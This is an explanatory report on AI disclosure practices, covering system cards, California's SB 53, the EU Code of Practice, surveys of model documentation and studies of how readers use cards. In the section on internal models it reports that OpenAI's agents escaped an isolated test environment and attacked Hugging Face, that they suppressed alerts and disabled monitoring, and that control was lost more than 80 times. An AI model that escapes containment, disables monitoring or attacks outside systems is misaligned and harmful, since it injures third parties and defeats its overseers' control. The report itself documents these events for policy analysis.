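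Publication can also help attackers. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, accept that details of safeguards could help people, or a misaligned model, get around them. They recommend publishing a summary and giving the details to regulators and trusted outside testers. British and American government testers, for instance, received non-public versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's filters and found weaknesses, and the companies used these findings to strengthen the filters. In software security, the theory of when to publish a vulnerability weighs the same danger against the pressure that publication puts on the maker to fix it.

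Test questions lose their value once they are public, because later models may be trained on them and score well by remembering the answers. This is a good reason to keep the questions private, but a poor one for withholding the scores, the method or a few sample questions. Developers can also report scores on a private set of questions, as with the ARC-AGI-1 results for Claude Opus 4.5.

Some disclosures could speed up competition. In an example from Charnock and colleagues, a developer reveals that it has moved much of its computing power to internal research, and rivals might then speed up their own research. The proposed remedy is again to tell only regulators or outsiders bound to secrecy, which protects the developer but leaves the public uninformed.

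Legal exposure is a harder objection to answer. A court can test a specific claim, and California's lawsuit against OpenAI in November 2026 relies partly on the company's public assurances about its safeguards. Charnock and colleagues reply that developers benefit from finding bad practices before those practices cause an accident, but concede that summaries can't remove the risk that regulators will dislike what they learn. California's law on frontier models helps honest developers by exempting statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time, but the exemption covers only that law's own ban on false statements.

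### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) made much of the voluntary practice mandatory on 1 January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the text. The act applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later training. It defines these companies as "frontier developers" and places more duties on "large frontier developers", those with annual revenue above $500 million.

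Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new model or a substantially modified one. The report gives basic facts such as the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of third-party evaluators. A system card or model card that contains this information meets the requirement.

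SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as the risk that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve one of three things: expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. The law does not require benchmark scores or the error rates by group that Mitchell and colleagues wanted, such as how often a smile detector is wrong about older men.

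Large developers must also publish and follow a framework, which sets out their own rules for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. They can change these rules but must publish and justify any material change within 30 days. A vague framework, like a vague model card, is hard to contradict. The Future of Life Institute found that companies published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, but that some frameworks lacked numerical thresholds or independent audits. It also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause.

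Developers may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must keep the full version for five years. They must also describe, as far as they safely can, what kind of information they removed and why, so readers at least learn that something is missing.

Europe relies more on confidential reports. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign it give a detailed report on each of their most capable models to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. They publish only summaries, and only where these are necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The code, as quoted by METR, also requires signatories to define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached.

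New York's RAISE Act applies from 1 January 2027. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, she announced that developers would have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits from 2028. A draft of California's SB 53, as described by the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, included annual third-party audits from 2030, but the final law instead requires large developers to disclose how much outside evaluators were involved.

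| Rule | Who | What | When | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Frontier developers | Transparency report with basic facts about the model | By deployment | Public |
| SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments and results | By deployment | Public |
| SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Framework for catastrophic risk | Yearly review; material changes within 30 days | Public |
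| SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Summaries of risk from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| SB 53 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | Within 15 days; within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, an appropriate authority |
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories with the most capable models | Model report | By the time the model goes on the EU market | AI Office; summaries to the public where necessary |
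| RAISE Act | Large developers | Safety incidents and periodic reports, among other duties | From 1 January 2027 | New York State |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers | Audits | From 2028 | Outside auditors |

In an August 2025 letter, OpenAI (2025) asked California to treat developers as compliant with its rules if they signed the EU Code or made a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency. The final law lets the Office of Emergency Services accept equivalent federal rules in place of California's, but only for incident reports.

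The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation. Only large developers face it, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. Disclosure theory shows how such a fine could work. If a silent company expects to lose an amount *f*, the size of the fine multiplied by the chance of paying it, the condition becomes *t* − 10 = *t*/2 − *f*, so *t* = 20 − 2*f*. An expected fine of 4 would shrink the silent group from the bottom 20% to the bottom 12%, and one of 10 would eliminate it. A large developer takes in more than $500 million a year, so even a maximum fine it was certain to pay would be less than 0.2% of its annual revenue.

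### Late cards and alleged violations

Before SB 53, a developer that released a model without a card broke at most a promise. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an experimental model in March 2025 and published its card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card, saying it wasn't a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July without a card and published one in August.

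None of these explanations would now decide whether a developer has to publish. SB 53 exempts models that outsiders receive mainly for development or evaluation, but calling a widely available product "experimental" would not qualify it for the exemption. Whether a model counts as frontier depends on the computing power used to train it, whatever its developer calls it. By September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were publishing their main safety documents on release day, though both companies had often done so before the law.

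The first public allegation that a company had violated SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, complained about OpenAI's release of the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had classified the model as "High" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project argued that the framework therefore required extra safeguards against a model that deceives its developer or sabotages safety research, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

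OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had clarified the wording in the model's report. OpenAI judged that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy but admitted that it had no definitive test and relied on indirect ones. The Midas Project countered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and that OpenAI should have clarified its rules before the release.

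OpenAI's interpretation may be right, but a company can excuse almost anything if it interprets its own rule in the same document where it applies that rule. The Attorney General's office declined to confirm or deny an investigation, and no public penalty appears to have followed.

The Midas Project's next complaint, in September, was easier for outsiders to check. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published in May, committed the company to assign each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories: cyber offense; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The Midas Project found no tiers in the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra, and counted at least three violations.

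OpenAI said it was confident that it complied. It called the Preparedness Framework, which it had used to assess these models, the foundation of its approach, and said the newer document explained how its practices fit the regulations. But the Preparedness Framework has no category for loss of control, the danger OpenAI had been warning about since the summer.

OpenAI may have written the tiers mainly for Europe, since the EU Code requires them and SB 53 only permits them. But OpenAI calls the newer framework a public governance document focused on specific regulatory obligations, so it is hard to treat as mere commentary. OpenAI may also have assigned the tiers without publishing them. If the document is its framework under SB 53, that would not satisfy the law, which requires a public summary of the results. Three violations would cost the company at most $3 million.

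### Models used only inside the company

Staff may use a model for months before its public card appears. SB 53 allows this because it requires a transparency report only when a developer "deploys" a model, which means making it available to a third party. A company that keeps a model for its own researchers doesn't have to publish a card for it.

OpenAI's agents showed in July 2026 that such models can harm outsiders. During internal testing, they escaped a supposedly isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes the agents as running on experimental versions of OpenAI's models. It also alleges that, during such experiments, OpenAI deliberately leaves out or removes safeguards that its public products have. If so, Hugging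 Face would have learned little about the danger it faced from even an accurate system card for a released product.

Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that SB 53 did not cover the attack. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, called the omission a mistake. The law's definition of a critical safety incident helps explain the gap. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and a cyberattack counts only if the harm is catastrophic. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, notes that OpenAI had opposed the law before asking for a stronger one in August.

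California responded to the attack by other means. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in August, and his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced a demand for documents at the end of September. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told CBS News that the company looked forward to providing information and that it had strengthened its safeguards and published its findings.

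Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. The front of the complaint cites California's ban on unfair business practices and its public-nuisance law, but not SB 53. SB 53 could still play a part, because the unfair-practices law can also cover breaches of other statutes. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from the allegedly risky ones. Those remedies could matter far more to a company of OpenAI's size than SB 53's fines.

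Much of the case is about disclosure. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public by saying it tested models in secure, closely monitored environments. He also accuses the company of answering his subpoenas with little more than blog posts, other public information and heavily edited messages. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Pusateri told the Associated Press that the lawsuit singles out OpenAI over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that the company has published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack. The court has not yet tested these allegations.

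Charnock and colleagues propose more regular disclosure about models that do privileged work inside a company, such as AI research, writing training data or maintaining the systems that run other models. They include models that are also sold to the public, because these can still help to train their successors. Some other researchers count only models that never leave the company.

They want developers to report on capabilities, usage, safeguards and governance. A developer would state, for instance, how long its models work without human direction, what share of changes to its training process a human expert reviews, and whether it has tried to make a model fool its monitors. It would publish benchmark scores after each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever came first. More sensitive details would go to regulators or trusted outsiders.

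The question about fooling monitors is practical. Bonta's lawsuit cites OpenAI's early October report that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. In July, the same month as the attack on Hugging Face, the Future of Life Institute had advised OpenAI to assess the risks of internal use before staff used a model widely, rather than afterwards.

Some of this information already reaches governments. SB 53 requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and the EU Code asks signatories to describe how they use a model to develop and oversee other models. Anthropic's periodic risk reports cover some of the same topics publicly. But California's public-records law doesn't apply to the summaries, so outsiders can't search them for counterexamples.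 From 2027 the office must publish a yearly report on critical safety incidents, but it will combine the incidents and leave out names, so readers won't be able to compare an incident with the card for the model that caused it.

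## Surveys of what the documents include and omit

The law requires only a few items, so developers decide most of what goes into their documents. To study these choices, researchers list items, such as the source of the training data or the results of a test for false statements, and mark each as present or absent in many documents. Some researchers add a middle mark for items that a developer mentions without details. They use the marks to calculate a score for each document or company, or the share of documents that contain an item.

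Any such score depends on which items are on the list. Suppose a card covers a model's design, licence and test results but leaves out misuse. If the list has one item for each of these four topics, the card scores three out of four, but it would score three out of ten if the list had seven items on misuse. The scores also don't measure accuracy, because the researchers usually check only that the information is there.

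### Cards on Hugging Face

*Systematic Analysis of 32,111 AI Model Cards* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) surveyed cards on Hugging Face, using a much larger sample than later surveys. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers often failed to describe their models' limitations and how they had evaluated them.

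In December 2025, *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) checked 100 cards from the same site for 11 categories of information and found a similar pattern. More than 90 of the cards covered the model's architecture (its internal design), the computing power it needs and the metrics used to test it. About 65 covered safety evaluation, about 60 covered bias, and about 60 listed uses to avoid. Only about 20 covered interpretability, the study of how a model produces its outputs.

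The paper states that safety-critical categories often fall below 50%, but among the percentages in its text, only the one for interpretability is that low. Its evidence about depth is more worrying, because many developers mentioned safety tests, bias and limitations but few gave details.

The cards are also hard to compare. Mitchell's template has nine sections, but Mamirov and colleagues found 947 different section names in the 100 cards and the documents for five frontier models. Usage information alone appeared under 97 names. Someone searching for "Intended use" would miss many cards that put the same information under another heading.

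Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. Good documentation is particularly important for these models because anyone can modify them, and the original developer can't monitor what happens to them afterwards. Most are also too small for California's SB 53 to cover.

| Item | Models out of 500 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Model card of any kind | 498 | 99.6% |
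| Explicit licence | 425 | 85.0% |
| Safety-specific fields | 376 | 75.2% |
| Acceptable-use policy (rules on what users may do) | 106 | 21.2% |

The researchers used keywords to identify which dangers the cards covered, and 256 cards contained at least one keyword for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The keyword list includes every word beginning with "capabilit", so a card that mentions a model's "coding capabilities" counts as covering these weapons. The number of cards that actually discuss them could be far lower.

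The researchers also found that many safety sections contained only general warnings, such as a statement that the model may produce harmful content. Developers rarely explained which tests they had run or what made the safeguards fail. They also rarely disclosed in a standard way whether a model was trained on another model's outputs. Without that disclosure, someone who builds on the model can't tell where its refusal behavior came from or whether it inherited another model's faults.

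The number of safety keywords varied mainly by developer. Meta's and Google's cards contained many, while Alibaba's Qwen cards contained few. Popularity, measured by downloads, explained less than 1% of the variation. This correlation can't show whether a better card would attract more users, which Liang and colleagues tested with an experiment.

A rule or safeguard can exist even if a model's documents don't mention it. Alibaba has published a usage policy for its Qwen models, but Chae and colleagues didn't count it because neither the cards nor the licences refer to it. Counting it would raise the share of models with an acceptable-use policy from 21.2% to 40.4%, since 96 of the 500 are Qwen models.

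Alibaba may be unable to enforce the policy it left off the card. American courts have generally been reluctant to enforce terms that users had no clear notice of, and most Qwen models come with a licence that grants broad rights to use them.

### Agents and image generators

A model card may not cover the products built on the model. The AI Agent Index, compiled by researchers from Cambridge, MIT, Stanford and other institutions, examines 45 fields for each of 30 prominent agents, using public information and correspondence with developers up to the end of 2025. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that the researchers found no public information for 198 of the 1,350 fields, or about 15%.

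The gaps in safety information were much larger than the average. Browser agents, which click and fill in forms on websites, lacked 64% of the safety-related fields, compared with 63% for business agents and 43% for chat agents. These fields cover subjects such as sandboxing, outside testing, known incidents and bug bounties (rewards for reporting faults). Developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents and no data from third-party tests for 23.

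Only four agents had their own system cards: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Leon Staufer, who led the update, argues that many developers focus on the safety of the underlying model and disclose little about the agent built on it. Almost all the agents from outside China run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. These models have their own cards, but the cards can't show how an agent behaves once another company has given it tools, memory and access to a user's accounts.

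Browser agents were among the least transparent, even though they were also among the most autonomous. A malicious web page could make such an agent spend money or reveal private data. Disclosure may have improved since the survey. OpenAI, for example, added a set of always-on agents to its Astra system card in September 2026.

Public documents for image and video generators have similar gaps. In *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety*, Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026) read the public documents for 14 widely used generators chosen from popular leaderboards. They checked whether each generator had a card and whether the card reported any evaluation concerning children, explicit content or child sexual abuse material (CSAM).

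Nine generators had cards, but only those for OpenAI's Sora and Sora 2 covered all three subjects. The card for DALL·E 3 covered explicit content but not the other two, and the remaining six covered none. Midjourney, Grok Imagine, Pika, Luma and Runway Gen 4.5 had no card.

Kale and colleagues warn that these gaps don't show which safeguards the companies use. Testing is unusually difficult because creating this material is illegal in the United States, even to test a model. Some developers therefore test substitute subjects, and others avoid such tests. A company might remove dangerous images from its training data and block certain prompts but have no test result to publish.

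Publishing more could help offenders find the generators with the weakest protection, but that risk doesn't explain why a company would publish no card at all.

### Biology tests in frontier reports

Frontier developers often write about safety at great length, but their readers may not be able to interpret the results. In 2025, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues proposed STREAM, a standard for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks. Its checklist of 28 criteria covers the test's relevance to a threat, its construction, elicitation, the model's scores, the scores for comparison and the conclusions.

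In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) checked three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, against the STREAM criteria. For most tests, two of the researchers separately marked each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied. All three researchers then met to settle disagreements, and invited the companies to object before finalising the results.

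Different reports followed different best practices. Of the 23 criteria in the combined comparison, eight were fully met by at least one report, another eight were met only partially, and the other seven were not met by any report, even partially.

Reporting on individual tests was much less complete. Counting criteria met at least partially, OpenAI met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test of laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long questions about biological risks. Anthropic met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google at most 5 of 19.

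| STREAM item | What it helps a reader judge | What the three reports contained |
|---|---|---|
| An example question and answer | How difficult the test is and how it relates to making a weapon | No examples |
| A detailed account of elicitation | Whether more effort could have raised the score | Some basic information, but no full account |
| Results that would have changed the conclusion | Whether the developer could have reached a different verdict | No concrete conditions |
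| Human scores | How the model compares with an expert | For a virology test, OpenAI and Anthropic gave them; Google didn't |
| Uncertainty | Whether a difference could be due to chance | For the same test, Google gave confidence intervals; the others didn't |
| Changes from the usual test method | Whether scores from different sources are comparable | OpenAI explained a change to one test clearly, but not the effect of its choice for the virology test |

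The virology test shows how a report can include a score and still mislead its readers. SecureBio designed the test to measure whether a model can troubleshoot laboratory procedures. OpenAI reported that o3 and its earlier model o1 both scored 59%, so a reader would reasonably conclude that o3 was no better than o1 at this.

OpenAI had used a version of the test in which the model picks one correct answer from several choices. SecureBio recommends a harder version, in which the model must identify every correct answer. When SecureBio later tested both models on the harder version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Scores on the easier version may have reached their ceiling, hiding the improvement.

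OpenAI had disclosed which format it used, so both the format and the score would count as present on a simple checklist. SecureBio published its recommended method after the o3 report came out, so the example is weak evidence that OpenAI hid anything. It still shows why developers need to explain how their choice of format could affect the result.

Google's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on six tests with those of earlier Gemini models but omitted human experts' scores. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores from other publications, the results were more alarming than an improvement over earlier models. Gemini outscored the experts on three tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three.

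But this comparison isn't entirely fair either, because the experts took a harder version of the virology test than Gemini did. The chart therefore makes Gemini look better than it should. A human baseline is useful only if readers know whether the people and the model took the same test.

Anthropic's report described a test that used a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons, but it gave no example question. Readers couldn't tell whether a high score meant that Claude could recall textbook facts or plan a difficult procedure. Reed and colleagues suggest publishing one example with the dangerous details removed.

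These results come from three reports, which the researchers chose because they were among the most detailed of the time. Many others were probably worse. The survey also excludes human uplift trials and red-teaming, which developers increasingly rely on when models do well on every benchmark. Reed and colleagues thought reports were becoming more detailed, so the 2025 scores shouldn't be taken as a measure of reports in 2026.

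### Why company rankings disagree

Some surveys score companies instead of individual documents. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) began a series on developers of foundation models, the large models on which other companies build products. The series was meant to show whether individual companies and the industry were becoming more transparent.

The mean score rose to 58 out of 100 in the 2024 edition, but *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reported a fall to 40. Companies tended to disclose evaluations of capabilities and risks but were less open about their methods and the involvement of outsiders. They also gave too little information for others to repeat the tests or to know whether the test questions had appeared in the training data.

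The fall could have happened without companies becoming more secretive, because the companies and the items on the list changed between editions. In an invented example, ten companies have a mean score of 58. The next year they disclose the same information, but three new companies join the survey and score 20 each, so the mean falls to 49. If the researchers then replace a fifth of the items and every company loses a fifth of its score, the mean falls to 39.

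The team announced in 2023 that it would adjust the items as AI and policy changed. Adjusting them keeps the index relevant but makes its trend harder to interpret. Scores also depend on how researchers collect information. Mamirov and colleagues note that the 2024 edition used information supplied directly by developers, so a company could get credit for facts that were hard to find in its ordinary documents.

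A score of 40 is therefore good evidence that companies still withheld much of the information the 2025 index covered, but weaker evidence that any particular company had started to disclose less. Comparing only the companies and items in both editions would better show whether any had.

The 2025 index ranked five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, in the middle. It attributes this to large companies wanting to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but having little reason to aim for a high one. Mamirov and colleagues, however, placed several large developers near the top of their ranking of 50 models. xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored about 80%, while most developers scored below 60%.

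Mamirov and colleagues divided their 100 points among eight sections. They used software to search for public documents, then had three language models classify the information on each subject as detailed, merely mentioned or absent, and used the majority result. Scoring all 50 models cost less than $3, which makes frequent updates possible, but a developer can lose points if the search misses a document.

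The weights favour companies that write about safety. Safety evaluation and critical risks together account for 45 of the 100 points, while training data accounts for 15. A developer that omitted only the training data section would score 85, and one that omitted only the two safety sections would score 55. Weighting all eight sections equally would narrow that gap from 30 points to 12.5.

Even with these weights, the models lost many points on safety. Deceptive behaviour was worth four points per model, or 200 across the 50 models, and the models lost 148 of them. They also lost 124 of 200 on hallucinations (false statements a model presents as fact) and 116 of 200 on child-safety evaluations.

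The Future of Life Institute rated xAI much lower. It gave the company a D in its winter 2025 index, at about the time that Mamirov and colleagues gave it 80%. In its summer 2026 index, it gave xAI an F overall and a D for information sharing.

The two surveys measured different things. Mamirov and colleagues gave credit for detailed information on a subject, while the Future of Life Institute's seven reviewers judged companies' practices on 37 indicators, which also covered subjects such as military work and whistleblower protection. Each reviewer decided how much weight to give the indicators within a domain, and the institute averaged their grades. The institute criticised xAI for having no tests of AI research ability and no procedure linking dangerous test results to release decisions, problems a company can have even if it documents its tests thoroughly.

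Anthropic did well in both surveys, but its top overall grade from the institute was only a C+. The institute acknowledges that it often can't tell whether a company has poor practices or hasn't disclosed good ones. It has to assume that official reports are truthful, so its grades don't show whether the claims in a system card are true.

The surveys' findings are more consistent about what is missing than about which company is best. Developers readily publish capabilities and scores, but much less of the information an outsider would need to interpret or repeat a safety test. This holds for small models on Hugging Face, for agents and, to a lesser extent, for frontier reports. The researchers used different lists and samples, so a flaw in one survey's design is unlikely to explain the agreement.

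### Attempts to improve reporting

Some of the gaps would be easy to fill. Reed and colleagues note that developers could copy the number of questions and the experts' scores from the paper that introduced a benchmark. They could also adopt each other's best practices, using STREAM as a checklist. Developers can still earn credit under STREAM for an item that is too sensitive to publish if an independent party has seen the details and publicly vouches for them.

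It is harder to state in advance which results would change a conclusion, because developers weigh several kinds of evidence and may have good reasons not to base a conclusion on a single score. Reed and colleagues therefore suggest that developers publish a set of results that would indicate higher risk, without being bound to follow it automatically.

People from frontier companies helped develop STREAM, but it is unclear whether any of those companies now follows it. Later reports contain some of the information it calls for. Anthropic, for example, published the threshold for its engineering test, but it gave no such figure for its CB-2 decision on novel weapons.

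In *Evaluation Cards* (June 2026), Reuel, Chim and colleagues argue that developers have been slow to adopt earlier reporting forms partly because filling them in takes work and repeats what is already in model cards. Their system collects existing results and benchmark descriptions from public sources and combines them automatically, so it can be useful without developers completing a new form.

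Each card lets readers trace a score to the exact test behind it. For example, readers can trace GPT-5's reported score of 0.994 on "MATH" to its accuracy on the advanced part of the MATH-500 benchmark. This prevents them from comparing it with a score from a different test also called "MATH".

The system then checks whether the settings needed to repeat the test are available, how complete the benchmark's documentation is, who reported the result, and whether it can be compared with other results. Researchers can see the technical details, and other readers get a plain-language summary. The cards show what is missing but don't give grades.

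Reuel and colleagues applied the system to about 102,000 results from 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. Of the 50,461 combinations of a model, a benchmark and a scoring method, 96.5% failed the first check because they lacked at least one basic setting. The missing setting was often the limit on answer length or the "temperature", which controls how random the model's choice of words is. For 180 pairs of models and benchmarks, both the developer and an outsider had reported results. The outsiders' entries contained 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers' contained none.

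The way the system collects data could explain part of this gap. It takes results from leaderboards, testing software and contributors, so it may miss a setting that a developer mentions only in a long report. The figures are better evidence of what readers can easily find than of everything developers have published.

Missing settings matter because readers often can't rely on a score alone. For 98.2% of the model and benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. Of the 181 groups of results from more than one organisation, 94 contained scores that differed by more than the system's 5% threshold. Without the settings, readers can't tell whether one tester made a mistake or the two ran different tests.

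Other researchers have proposed changes to the model card. Mamirov and colleagues want a core of 20 to 30 machine-readable fields. Chae and colleagues propose a safety card for open-weight models that lists which other models influenced the model, what happened when testers tried to misuse it, and which risks nobody tested. They accept that a long form could make the most useful information harder to find, but argue that software developers can handle more detail than ordinary consumers.

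So far, the law does little to require a common format. A company can comply with SB 53 without adopting STREAM or any of the other proposals. Evaluation Cards depend less on developers' cooperation, and Reuel and colleagues say work to integrate them with Hugging Face is under way. Integration would show more readers which test settings are missing, but the missing settings would still have to come from someone who ran the test.

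## Studies of how readers use cards

Even a complete card helps only if people read it, understand it and make better decisions because of it. Researchers have studied this mainly by counting downloads, interviewing readers and asking people how much they trust what they see. These methods show more about what attracts readers than about whether they choose safer models.

### An experiment with downloads

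Models with cards are downloaded far more often on Hugging Face than models without them. In *What's documented in AI?* (2024), Liang, Rajani and colleagues counted 74,970 models on the site in October 2022. About 43% had cards, and those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The cards of the 100 most-downloaded models averaged 521 words, compared with 191 for all cards.

These figures don't show that a card attracts users, because a well-funded team may build a better model and also have time to describe it. To test whether one does, the researchers added detailed cards to 42 models and tracked their downloads. The models were among the 5,000 most downloaded on the site, dated from 2021 or 2022, and had no card or one of at most 100 words. One of the researchers, a Hugging Face employee, wrote the new cards, which took about 40 minutes each and averaged just under 600 words. For comparison,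 the team randomly selected 92 models that met the same conditions and left their cards unchanged.

The team uploaded 26 cards in the week of 7 November 2022 and the other 16 a week later. It compared each model's average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after the upload, measuring the change relative to the model's earlier average so that one very popular model couldn't dominate the result. Any change the comparison models shared presumably had some other cause, so the team estimated the cards' effect as the difference between the two groups' changes.

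| Batch | Change with new cards | Change in comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| First, 26 models | +2.2% (95% confidence interval −1.5% to 5.9%) | +2.4% (0.5% to 4.4%) |
| Second, 16 models | +29.0% (10.6% to 47.5%) | No significant change |

Only the second batch showed an effect, and it was large. Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. This is a weak explanation, because Thanksgiving fell on 24 November, within three weeks of both uploads, and the comparison models went through the same holiday. The difference between batches more likely comes from the small samples. The second batch had only 16 models, so a few that became popular for unrelated reasons could account for much of the rise. The paper describes random selection only for the comparison group, so the 42 models may have differed from the others to begin with. The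 researchers call for larger randomized studies.

A clear rise in downloads would still show little about safety. Suppose 100 people a week download a smile detector, and its developer adds a card with installation instructions and a warning about errors on older men. The instructions attract 40 new users, and the warning turns away 10 people who were building apps for retirement homes, so downloads rise by 30%. Downloads would rise just as much if the card had no warning and attracted 30 new users, all building apps for retirement homes. A card with only a good warning would probably reduce downloads, and so would be judged a failure by the experiment's measure.

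Downloads also don't show whether anyone read the card, and one automated program can download the same model many times. In a better experiment, researchers would ask developers to choose a model for a particular group of users, give the cards to only half of the developers, and then test the chosen models on that group.

### Interviews with readers, and help for writers

Interviews can show why a reader misunderstands a card. In *Interactive Model Cards* (2022), Crisan and colleagues argue that ordinary cards mostly suit experts in machine learning or language processing. They designed cards that let readers explore the documentation and try out the model on the same page. Thirty participants thought aloud as they used different versions of the standard and interactive cards, and answered an interviewer's questions. The researchers grouped the comments into themes, such as guidance, skepticism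 and trust, and used them to write design guidelines.

Readers who can try the model don't have to rely entirely on the developer's choice of tests. Someone who runs a forum for farmers can type in a sentence about slaughtering pigs and see whether a toxicity filter flags it. But a few tries can reassure people too easily. If a model fails on one input in ten, a reader who tries five inputs has a 59% chance of seeing no failures (0.9⁵). The test results on the card are still the better guide to how often the model fails.

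Thirty interviews are enough to find confusing parts of a card, but not to show how common the confusion is. Because the study only sorted participants' comments, it also doesn't show whether interactive cards lead people to better models.

Some confusion starts with the card's writer. Liang and colleagues report that Hugging Face's own user study found the sections on limitations and uses the hardest to write, though readers need those sections most when deciding whether a model suits a job. In *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2022) used nudges, or small prompts, to encourage developers to document more. Better prompts could help readers more than a better layout, since no layout can make up for a limitation that the developer never wrote down.

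### Short labels and trust

Short labels are easier to read, and people seem to like them. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) showed participants AI labels modeled on energy labels and Nutri-Score, the colored grade on many European foods. The study found the labels valuable because they were accessible and could pass on knowledge. It also found that technical content was hard to understand, some metrics were unclear, and it was hard to serve very different audiences with one label.

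The researchers acknowledge the study's weaknesses. They recruited through social media, which probably attracted people already interested in AI labels and missed skeptics. They also presented labels they had made themselves, so participants may have been polite. Participants did not use the labels to make real decisions.

Because the design was familiar, participants' experience with food and energy labels may also have influenced their answers. Outside a study, someone who has learned to rely on an "A" on a refrigerator may rely just as much on an "A" for a chatbot, although chatbot developers have no shared standard test like the one appliance makers use for electricity use.

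Most experiments on trust have used labels that identify a text or an image as AI-generated. These labels describe a piece of content and give no information about a model's error rates. The experiments are still useful because they show how people react to a few words from a source they can't check.

*Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025) reports a laboratory study in which participants rated their trust in health texts. People wrote some of the texts and a language model wrote the others. The researchers labelled texts from both sources as human or AI, so some labels were false.

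| Who wrote the text | Trust with "human" label | Trust with "AI" label |
|---|---|---|
| A person | 3.67 | 3.56 |
| A language model | 3.92 | 3.78 |

Participants trusted the AI-written texts more than the human-written ones, but an AI label lowered trust in both, by 0.11 points for human texts and 0.14 for AI texts. The difference between the two drops was not statistically significant, so the label lowered trust about as much when it was false as when it was true. An online survey of other participants produced closely matching results. The effect is modest, at roughly a fifth of the usual spread in people's scores.

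Trust scores can't show whether a label improved anyone's judgement, because lower trust helps people reject wrong advice but can also lead them to reject good advice. Researchers would have to mix accurate and inaccurate advice and check whether the label helped people tell them apart. Model labels need the same test, since a label could make people trust every model a little more without helping them avoid the bad ones.

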